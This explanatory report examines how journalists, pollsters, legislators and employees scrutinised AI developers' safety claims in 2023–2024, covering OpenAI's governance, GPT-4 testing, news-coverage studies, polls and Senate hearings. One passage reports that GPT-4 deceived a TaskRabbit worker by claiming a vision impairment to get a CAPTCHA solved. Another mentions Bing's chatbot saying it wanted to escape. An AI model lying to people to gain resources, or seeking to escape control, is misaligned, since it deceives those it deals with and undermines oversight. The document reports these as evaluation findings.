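# Scrutiny of AI Developers' Safety Claims in 2023 and 2024 and Its Effect on Company Governance

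## What AI companies claimed about safety, and who could check it

In 2023 and 2024, journalists, legislators, voters and the companies' own employees began to test leading AI developers' claims about the safety of their products. During those years, the companies also made promises to governments, wrote safety policies, set up board committees and rewrote employment contracts. It is much harder to show that the scrutiny caused these changes than to show that both occurred.

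The scrutiny grew out of the success of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the leading frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Training such a model produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and sold access over the internet, so outsiders could question the model but could not examine its internal workings.

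### The developers and who governed them

Three of the five leading developers belonged to ordinary listed companies. In April 2023, Google combined its own AI researchers with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave researchers the weights of its Llama model in February 2023. Microsoft built products on OpenAI's models and was OpenAI's main investor. The boards of such companies can overrule management on any decision, including a model release, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. At Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders held most of the votes.

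Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance. By May 2025, OpenAI was calling the public benefit corporation the standard form for its rivals.

OpenAI's arrangement was the strangest of the five, and much of what happened later turned on it. It had four layers:

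1. At the top sat a nonprofit, founded in Delaware in 2015 as a tax-exempt charity. Its mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits humanity; OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
2. The nonprofit owned a small company whose only role was to manage the businesses below it.
3. That company was the general partner, the partner with the power to decide, in a limited partnership that OpenAI created in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing. Investors and employees held stakes in the partnership without controlling it.
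4. The partnership was the majority owner of a further company, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's management company ran this one too.

The partnership was a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, with lower limits to follow for later rounds, and that everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. A cap that high would not restrain anyone for years, but the voting rules mattered sooner. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and, as VentureBeat reported, Microsoft's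 licence did not cover any system past that point.

The legal force of all this came largely from contracts. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had created the company's duty to put the mission first in an operating agreement. Investors accepted it in writing. The same paperwork advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". But Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, a legal analysis of the structure, warned that even the most careful design fails if the directors do not do their duty, and the money pulled the other way. When Microsoft made its large new investment in January 2023, Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen the terms, wrote that OpenAI would "effectively have to hand over control" to Microsoft until it had earned enough to make certain payments. On paper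 the nonprofit still controlled everything. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that year, in words that Analytics India Magazine later quoted: "The board can fire me; I think that's important." In November 2023 it did, and he was back within days. (The caps are gone now. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business has been a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, with ordinary shares.)

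### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement by a developer about how safe its models are, how it tests them, what it will spend on safety or who can stop a release. Each of these four kinds of claim needs different evidence. The clearest early examples come from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

On its product page for GPT-4, OpenAI stated that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. This figure is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 10% of such requests, GPT-4 would answer 1.8%, and if GPT-3.5 had answered half, GPT-4 would answer 9%. OpenAI had measured the improvement on its own internal evaluations. Anyone could try disallowed requests on the public product, and many people did, but their tests were different from OpenAI's.

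**Claims about a testing process.** OpenAI also said that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and had worked with more than 50 outside experts. Much of that work was red-teaming, or testing a model by trying to make it do harm. The *GPT-4 System Card* reported the results. A system card is a document published with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.

One test in OpenAI's frank system card for GPT-4 shows how much a safety finding could depend on how the test was run. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examine whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. The center connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then set it tasks such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In one task, the model got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit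 to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep robots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The center concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at the overall job. But it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which was better in some relevant ways, and it could not give the model extra training for the task. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both the released version and the extra training, but it had already released the model.

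Some public accounts of GPT-4's testing are hard to reconcile. OpenAI reported that its red-teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, told the Financial Times that he had used it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023). Both accounts may be true, since White had connected the model to scientific papers and other sources, and suggesting a compound is not the same as engineering one. Readers could not verify this without the test records.

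**Claims about resources.** In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing power to the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people, which it aimed to solve within four years (Fortune, 2024). Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the amount it spent on the problem. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and a fifth of that would be a much smaller share of what it expected to own by 2027.

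**Claims about who can stop a release.** In a paper for the British government's AI summit of November 2023, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI used a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. It said the process began in 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through it.

A former OpenAI employee later exposed a gap in this account from Microsoft. In February 2023, some months before Microsoft wrote it, the company's new Bing chatbot alarmed reporters by declaring love and saying it wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India had apparently encountered the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that its tests in India, which had begun in 2020, used "earlier models". In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the safety board's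 approval. Microsoft denied this, and NZ Herald published a version of the article that still contained the denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself, according to the updated report (Roose, 2024). It said that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had approved the tests only later.

Correcting one fact about one test took about sixteen months and a former employee willing to talk. Even then, Microsoft's accounts did not quite match. Its spokesman said in 2024 that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology, while its paper for the summit mentioned no predecessor. The two accounts may only be using different names for the same body.

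### Why outsiders could not check

No law in the United States required AI developers to run safety tests or report the results, and the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. No government body evaluated advanced models until Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these came with no means of monitoring them. The paper's scores for the companies had to rely on what each one chose to publish.

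*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes what a proper check would need. It covers the written safety policies that companies began to publish in late 2023, but the same approach fits their earlier claims. A reviewer could start with published policies and organisation charts, then read internal reports, interview staff, and finally examine the models and the systems that monitor them. At the start of 2023, the public had some of the policies and charts but almost none of the rest. Meta's release of weights was a partial exception, since a researcher who holds the weights can test the model directly. However, the weights don't show what the developer tested before release or who could have blocked the release.

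Employees knew more, but their contracts restricted what they could say. In June 2024, a group of current and former staff, most of them from OpenAI, wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns." Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, told Roose that whistleblower protections typically covered reports of illegal activity. Where no law governed model testing, an employee who thought the testing inadequate had no illegal activity to report.

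Homewood and colleagues count boards of directors among those who may not be able to tell whether a company follows its own policies, and this seems to have been true of OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who was a director when ChatGPT launched, said the board learned of the launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). The New Yorker published a more serious allegation in 2026, which IBTimes UK relayed in *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Altman allegedly told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, but when Toner asked for the documents, she reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. If this is true, the claim proved false the first time someone with the power to see the documents asked for them, and nobody outside the company routinely had that power.

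### The few legal handles

Three older bodies of American law did apply to what the companies said, though legislators had written none of them with AI in mind.

Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive statements in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it nationally, can demand internal documents and had long used the law against companies that broke their own privacy policies. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. To count as deceptive, a statement must be likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The claim "82% less likely" on a product page comes close to meeting that test, but a pledge about computing power, or about which committee reviews a release, has much less to do with what a customer pays for.

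Securities law forbids false or misleading statements to investors about facts that a reasonable investor would think important. It covers private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as listed ones, although only listed companies must file regular public reports. It is a weak check on safety claims because it protects investors who lose money, and an investor who profits from a hasty release has no complaint. OpenAI's investors had also signed papers warning them that the company might never make a profit.

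Charity law was the most promising of the three, but it applied only to OpenAI. A charity's assets must stay devoted to charitable purposes even if its directors come to prefer something else, and Delaware's attorney general can act to protect those assets and make directors perform their duties. California's attorney general may have authority over the assets in that state, but only Delaware has authority over the make-up of the board. Few others can intervene. The federal tax authority is concerned with whether a charity has a valid purpose, and much less with whether it is the original one. Aprill and colleagues thought that ousted directors might be able to sue the remaining ones, and that a Delaware court might, rarely, authorise someone else to sue. They also called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" and doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could intervene effectively. That was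 a reasonable expectation in January 2024, but it proved too pessimistic, as OpenAI completed its October 2025 restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with both attorneys general.

### Telling influence from coincidence

With so little on record, a change that follows criticism proves little about what caused it. Companies revise their policies all the time, and in 2023 hardly a month passed without criticism of some kind. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had done after making a commitment, partly to show whether they had changed anything they would not have changed anyway. Without such reports one has to work from the outside, with four questions:

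- Did the change follow the pressure?
- Did the company give the pressure as its reason?
- Had the company already planned the change?
- Did the change survive when attention moved on?

The order of events can rule out scrutiny as the cause of a change, but can't prove it was. A company's stated reason is some evidence, but the company may want to appear responsive, or may not want to admit that critics influenced it. Evidence that the company had already planned the change is the strongest, and the hardest to get because plans are internal. Whether a change lasts is better evidence of its value than of its cause. A short-lived change can even suggest that scrutiny caused it, since a promise that lapses as soon as reporters lose interest was quite likely made to satisfy them.

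Larkfield, an invented developer, signs a contract in January with an outside laboratory to test its next model. In March a newspaper reveals that Larkfield released its current model without any outside testing. In May the company announces that outsiders will test every future model and that it will publish their reports, and it refers to "concerns raised this spring". Over the following year, while newspapers cover other subjects, Larkfield releases two models. The laboratory tests both, but Larkfield publishes only the first report.

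The article cannot have caused the first test, because the January contract shows that the test was already planned. The announcement nevertheless came after the article and more or less credited it. The promise to publish is the likeliest effect of the pressure, since nothing before March points to any such plan, but the promise lasted for one model. It is unclear whether the pressure led to the second test. Larkfield may have gone ahead with it because it had publicly promised to, or because it had found the first test useful and renewed the contract.

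## News coverage and public opinion in 2023 and 2024

AI risk became front-page news between February and May 2023, starting with the Bing chatbot. After reporters published long excerpts from their conversations with it, Microsoft limited each chat to five questions, saying that long sessions could confuse the model. The limit came within days of the most alarming articles, and Microsoft began to relax it the following week. Microsoft may have been reacting to bad press, or it may have just understood a fault in its product, which would fit its technical explanation.

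On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry signed it, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press (Nerlich, 2023). No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter and did not suggest that the letter had changed OpenAI's plans.

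Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said Google had acted responsibly.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before a Senate committee two weeks earlier. The signatories made no commitments that anyone could later check. But their signatures show that by the end of May the companies' own leaders were helping to raise the alarm, rather than only responding to outsiders who raised it.

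### How much of the news was about extinction

Several groups of researchers have counted articles, and most of their counts suggest that extinction did not dominate coverage of AI that spring.

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The articles covered the year from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with the launch of ChatGPT in the middle. They report a tenfold rise in media attention in their abstract, but their article counts show a rise of a little over sixfold, from an average of 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it.

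Software labeled each of the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation it described. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images was labeled "warning", with the artists as the speaker. After the launch, warnings became three times as common relative to other labels, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Two of the researchers then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. The other earlier sentences often presented AI as the remedy or were neutral. Much of the change came from specific abuses such as fraud, which chatbots had made easier. But broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count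 and 30.5% by the other's.

The study's closest measure of talk about extinction is its count of articles that mention AGI. These made up about 1.9% of AI articles in both halves of the year, but their number rose from 15 to 100 because AI coverage as a whole grew so much. Someone browsing general news was therefore perhaps six or seven times more likely to come across a mention of AGI in the second half, while someone who read only AI news was no more likely to. AGI is a rough stand-in for extinction, though, and the data end one day after the extinction statement, so they leave out nearly all the coverage it prompted.

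Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to select the articles that reported harms or risks, 16,312 in all, and to sort those risks into six categories. An article could count in more than one category. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the selected articles, and legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks ranked fifth at 7.24%, ahead of environmental risks. They were somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

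These figures are uncertain. The researchers could not get nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links. In a test on 1,060 items, the model put about 15% in a plainly wrong category, and it did so badly on six of the original twelve categories that the researchers dropped them. In each remaining category, it caught at least 70% of the cases that human readers found. Even if it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and wrongly added none, the true share would be only about 10%. A more serious problem is that the study pooled 34 months of coverage, which could easily hide a few weeks in which extinction led the news.

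The measured share of coverage also depends heavily on how researchers define each category of risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up study of six countries, used a different list of risks and placed 20% of American articles about harm under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes chatbots whose safeguards break easily as well as human extinction, so 20% is a poor estimate of the share of news about AI catastrophe. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about the weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones about mass harm and loss of control.

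The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen, who analysed AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that writers in all three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. The coverage also treated AI's impact as unavoidable, while leaving open what it would be. A comparison with the atom bomb can appear in an article about jobs or elections, so existential language may have spread further than a count of articles about existential risk would suggest. Magalhães said that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists had served the interests of the big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who wanted to resist it. If he is right, heavy coverage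 did not always amount to scrutiny, since a reporter who takes a product's arrival for granted has less reason to ask whether its maker should have released it.

The belief that extinction dominated the news is wrong about the share of coverage. Nerlich found only about 2,000 articles containing both "existential risk" and AI in a database of English-language news going back to 2005, while Ryazanov and colleagues collected more than twice that number of general AI articles from 18 websites in six months. The belief may well be right about front pages in May and June 2023, but none of these counts gave a front-page story more weight than a short item, and nobody counted those weeks separately.

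### A jump in concern, then a plateau

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) put it at 52%, based on a survey of 11,201 adults conducted from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld (2023) that the 14-point rise in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion".

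The rise then stopped, with Pew Research Center (2026) reporting 51% for August 2024, 50% for June 2025 and 52% for June 2026. Pew worded the question a little differently in 2021, so that first result is only loosely comparable with the later ones, but the jump does not depend on it. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which makes the series more reliable than most online polls.

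The jump in concern coincided with the surge in coverage, but the timing alone doesn't show that the news caused it. Millions of people were trying the technology for themselves in the same months. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), a report by the British polling firm Public First, found that a third of American adults had already used ChatGPT by March 2023. Pew Research Center (2023) also found that the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose only from 26% to 33% between December and August, half as much as concern did. Some people probably grew worried because of what they read and others because of what they saw the product do, but the polls cannot separate the two.

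Within this plateau, younger and older adults moved in opposite directions, and the two shifts largely cancelled out in the total. According to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Pew's question about AI in daily life does not measure trust in the companies developing it. The most quoted figures on views of the companies come from an online YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, conducted from 18 to 21 July 2023. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI and 72% preferred to slow its development.

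The new think tank that sponsored the poll openly took a side. It announced that it would advocate for a cautious approach and "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it said the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". YouGov is an established pollster, but a sponsor can influence a poll by choosing the questions and which answers to put in the press release. This release was also careless. It gave two different figures, 83% and 86%, for voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. It also said that 72% wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster, but AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which collected the wording of many polls, gives the second figure as 12%. The 8% seems to come from another question, in which voters first read brief arguments and 82% then chose to go "slowly and deliberately".

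Pollsters with no such campaign also found distrust, though less of it. The AI Literacy Lab (2023) at Northeastern University reported that 56% of Americans did not think private companies should set the standards for AI by themselves, and that 55% were not confident that AI would be developed responsibly. In Public First's poll, only 26% thought the developers of an AI system should decide what people may do with it, while half supported a new regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Few respondents can have known what safety claims the companies had made, and they had no more access to test records than anyone else outside the companies, so these results were not judgments of any particular claim.

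### How wording changed the answers

Adding a single answer option can greatly change how many people say they want AI slowed down. In the July poll, voters chose between slowing the development and deployment of AI and speeding them up, and 72% chose slower. Four months earlier, Public First (2023) had asked 2,052 American adults a similar question with a third option, to continue "around the same pace as we do now". In that poll, 33% chose slower, 39% the same pace and 11% faster, and 16% did not know.

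Depending on the poll it cited, a newspaper could have reported that 72% of Americans wanted AI slowed or that only 33% did. The results are much closer if we exclude people who chose the middle option or had no opinion. In Public First's poll, 44% wanted a change of pace, and three-quarters of them wanted AI to go slower. In the July poll, using the 12% figure for those who wanted it to go faster, 84% wanted a change, and about six in seven of them wanted it slower.

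If Public First had not offered the middle option, and the 39% who chose it had split in the same proportion as everyone else, three to one for slower, the slower side would have gained about 29 points and reached 62%, with about 21% for faster. The middle option would then explain most of the gap between the polls, but ten points would remain. The assumption may be wrong, since people who are content with the present pace might split differently. The July poll also surveyed voters rather than all adults, and a lot had happened since Public First finished its interviews on 19 March, three days before the pause letter came out.

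Three later or larger surveys help show which answer was typical. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a 2023 survey in which the nonprofit Sentience Institute asked whether AI development was too fast, fine or too slow. In January 2024, Verasight gave 1,000 adults an argument for slowing AI development and one for speeding it up, then asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale (*More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*). YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace.

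| Poll | Slower, or too fast now | Same pace, or neither | Faster, or too slow now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2023 | 72% | not offered | 12% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| YouGov, May to June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |

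In four of these polls, far more people wanted AI development to go slower than faster, and in Public First's, those who wanted a change favored slowing down by three to one. In 2023 and early 2024, only the poll without a middle option found a majority for slowing down. Verasight found a large group on the faster side mostly because its scale let people lean slightly towards speed; only about 10% chose the far end. YouGov's 2026 figure is much higher than any comparable figure from 2023. This is weak evidence that more people came to want a slower pace while Pew's measure of concern stayed flat, because the pollsters and questions differed.

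Support for the six-month pause also varied with the question's wording. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour across several versions of the question in 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 51% after it dropped a reference to more than a thousand signatories and added that other technology leaders disagreed. But one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still backed the pause, so the counterargument alone can't explain the drop. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the letter, later reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. But that description combines two policies, and someone who wanted strict regulation but didn't mind fast development would have had good reason to agree with it.

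### Worry and votes

Politicians and companies looking at these numbers would want to know the issue's salience, meaning how much it influences people's decisions, especially their votes. AI's salience was very low. AI Impacts, citing Gallup's 2023 polling, noted that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important problem. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute acknowledged, in the same release as its 72% figure, that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

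Dupont and colleagues had found much the same in March 2023, when they asked about AI alongside other dangers. A majority (56%) were worried about AI, but more were worried about a major international war (79%) and climate change (66%). When they asked which dangers could really cause a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years, AI came last on the list, at 28%.

Answers about extinction were especially inconsistent. In the July poll, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, wording that closely matched the May statement. AI Impacts noted that the median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% in one survey and 15% in another, depending on how the pollster framed the question. It argued that people's real estimate must be well below 15%, because they rated several other threats as greater. Agreeing with a pollster's statement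 about extinction takes little effort, and most people who agreed seem to have returned to other concerns.

None of these surveys asked whether AI had changed anyone's vote. Fewer than 1% of people named it as the top problem, so it cannot have decided many votes in 2023. Concern about jobs is more likely to affect votes than concern about extinction. Unemployment was already the most commonly chosen risk in Public First's poll, at 44%, and the share of Americans who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

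The YouGov and Pew polls came too late to influence the companies' voluntary commitments, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. YouGov finished interviewing for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute that day, and Pew started its survey ten days later. Earlier polls, such as Public First's and those on the pause, were available in time, but they showed a public that was curious as well as uneasy, with 39% of Americans feeling positive about AI in March and 20% negative. Polling probably mattered more later, when people who were already arguing over legislation could use it to support their case. In 2024, both sides of the fight over a California AI bill had polls to quote.

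### Whether extinction talk crowded out present harms

Many researchers thought the alarm of 2023 focused on the wrong risks. Soon after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the industry replied that it dwelt on hypothetical future dangers and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. On this view, attention is limited, and concern about extinction diverts it from discrimination and fraud. The objection is especially relevant to safety claims, because outsiders can test whether a hiring tool is biased today. A debate about catastrophe may be more comfortable for a company, since nobody can audit its assurance that it is taking a future catastrophe seriously.

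In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about catastrophic AI risk makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern throughout.

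A separate survey, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, fits with this. It estimated that Americans would on average agree that AI poses a significant danger, and also with a statement putting ethical problems such as bias and privacy ahead of more speculative harms. Respondents leaned slightly against a statement in favour of accelerating AI, which suggests they were not simply agreeing with whatever they read. The two statements they accepted are in tension if taken literally, but most people seem to have understood both as reasons for caution.

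The studies of news coverage also don't show that warnings about extinction crowded out reporting on other AI risks. Ryazanov and colleagues found that reports of specific abuses and reports of vague, sweeping threats both increased after ChatGPT's launch. In the 27-country sample, articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risks by seven to one. Coverage of bias or surveillance might still have grown faster without the extinction statement.

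The experiments do not answer a stronger version of the objection. A person who reads a few headlines can add a new worry to old ones without having to choose between them. But a legislative hearing lasts a few hours and a government institute has a fixed budget, so officials must choose, and surveys of the public cannot show which concerns they left out.

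## Congress, the White House and the voluntary commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden joined briefly. According to the White House (2023), they discussed making AI systems more transparent, checking their safety, and protecting them from attackers. The executives promised only to keep engaging with the administration. Seven companies separately agreed to take part in a public evaluation of their systems, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*. Meta was not among the seven or at the meeting.

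Twelve days later, Sam Altman told the Senate in writing that OpenAI looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps" on the risks of AI. So some joint announcement was already expected by the middle of May, though the official account did not suggest it. This was before most of the events that might seem to have caused the July announcement.

### Altman before the Senate

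Altman testified on 16 May to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises the AI industry. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

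All three witnesses were under oath. Altman's spoken claims went somewhat further than his written ones, but no senator asked about the difference. He told the senators that before releasing any new system OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). In his written statement, he mentioned only expert feedback and a "preliminary" evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, and said OpenAI was still exploring other kinds of outside validation (Altman, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023).

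He also wrote that GPT-4 refused disallowed requests more than 99% of the time. OpenAI's product page advertised that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer such requests. If both figures came from the same test, GPT-3.5 had answered fewer than about 6% of them, and the improvement was less than five percentage points.

Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release. Altman said that the months of safety work after GPT-4 was trained had included "deciding also what the standards were going to be". OpenAI had therefore set its safety standards for release after building the model. Coons, short of time, steered him back to another question.

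When Senator John Kennedy demanded specifics, Altman proposed three things:

- a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers
- audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency

He suggested two ways to decide who needed a licence. The easier way was to set a threshold for the computing power used in training. He preferred the second, which was to list dangerous abilities, and when pressed for examples he named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

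Altman's licensing proposal was more modest than the headlines implied. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems closer to AGI, not for "what these models are capable of today", so GPT-4 might never have needed a licence. His written statement also proposed "licensing or registration", and registration could mean little more than notifying the government.

Several senators liked the idea of an agency, but Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate and that he would rather let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned the witnesses that they would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

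Congress never created the agency. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony. He now urged the country to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Critics could still hold him to his earlier words. A U.S. Senate letter (2024) quoted his statement that outside testing before release was "vital" and contrasted it with reports that OpenAI had put profits ahead of safety.

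### Meta's weights and the FTC's demand

Three weeks after the hearing, on 6 June, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's release of Llama. Meta had released the model to approved researchers in February, and within days someone had put the full model on a file-sharing network. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), the senators wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. As an example, they said that Llama wrote a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to write.

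They asked Meta nine questions, with answers due in nine days. The questions included how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public, and whether it could publish something like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The last request shows how legislators can use one company's voluntary document as a standard for its competitors.

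The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, and that closed ones could leave the field to a few large firms. But they thought that, for now, companies could control centralised models better. Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, and Meta restated its commitment to open science. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans to make the next version available to businesses, and Meta released it in July as Llama 2. The letter had no visible effect that summer on Meta's policy of sharing weights.

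In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, which was harder to ignore than the letter to Meta. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* compares such a demand to a subpoena that an agency issues before any lawsuit, in an investigation that is supposed to be private. The Washington Post published a leaked copy of the demand to OpenAI on 13 July.

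The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had misused people's data, and whether it had been unfair or deceptive about risks to consumers, including harm to their reputations (Mintz (2023), a law firm's report, quotes both questions). Marcus had told the Senate about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (Bartz, Dey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the FTC asked what OpenAI had done about its products' potential to produce that kind of falsehood.

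The demand also reached directly into OpenAI's safety claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists some of what the agency requested:

- every advertisement or public statement about the capabilities or accuracy of OpenAI's products
- every disclosure about their limitations and risks
- any research into how well consumers understood the products
- descriptions of how OpenAI had marketed them to businesses

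With these records, the agency could have compared what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew and with what its customers understood.

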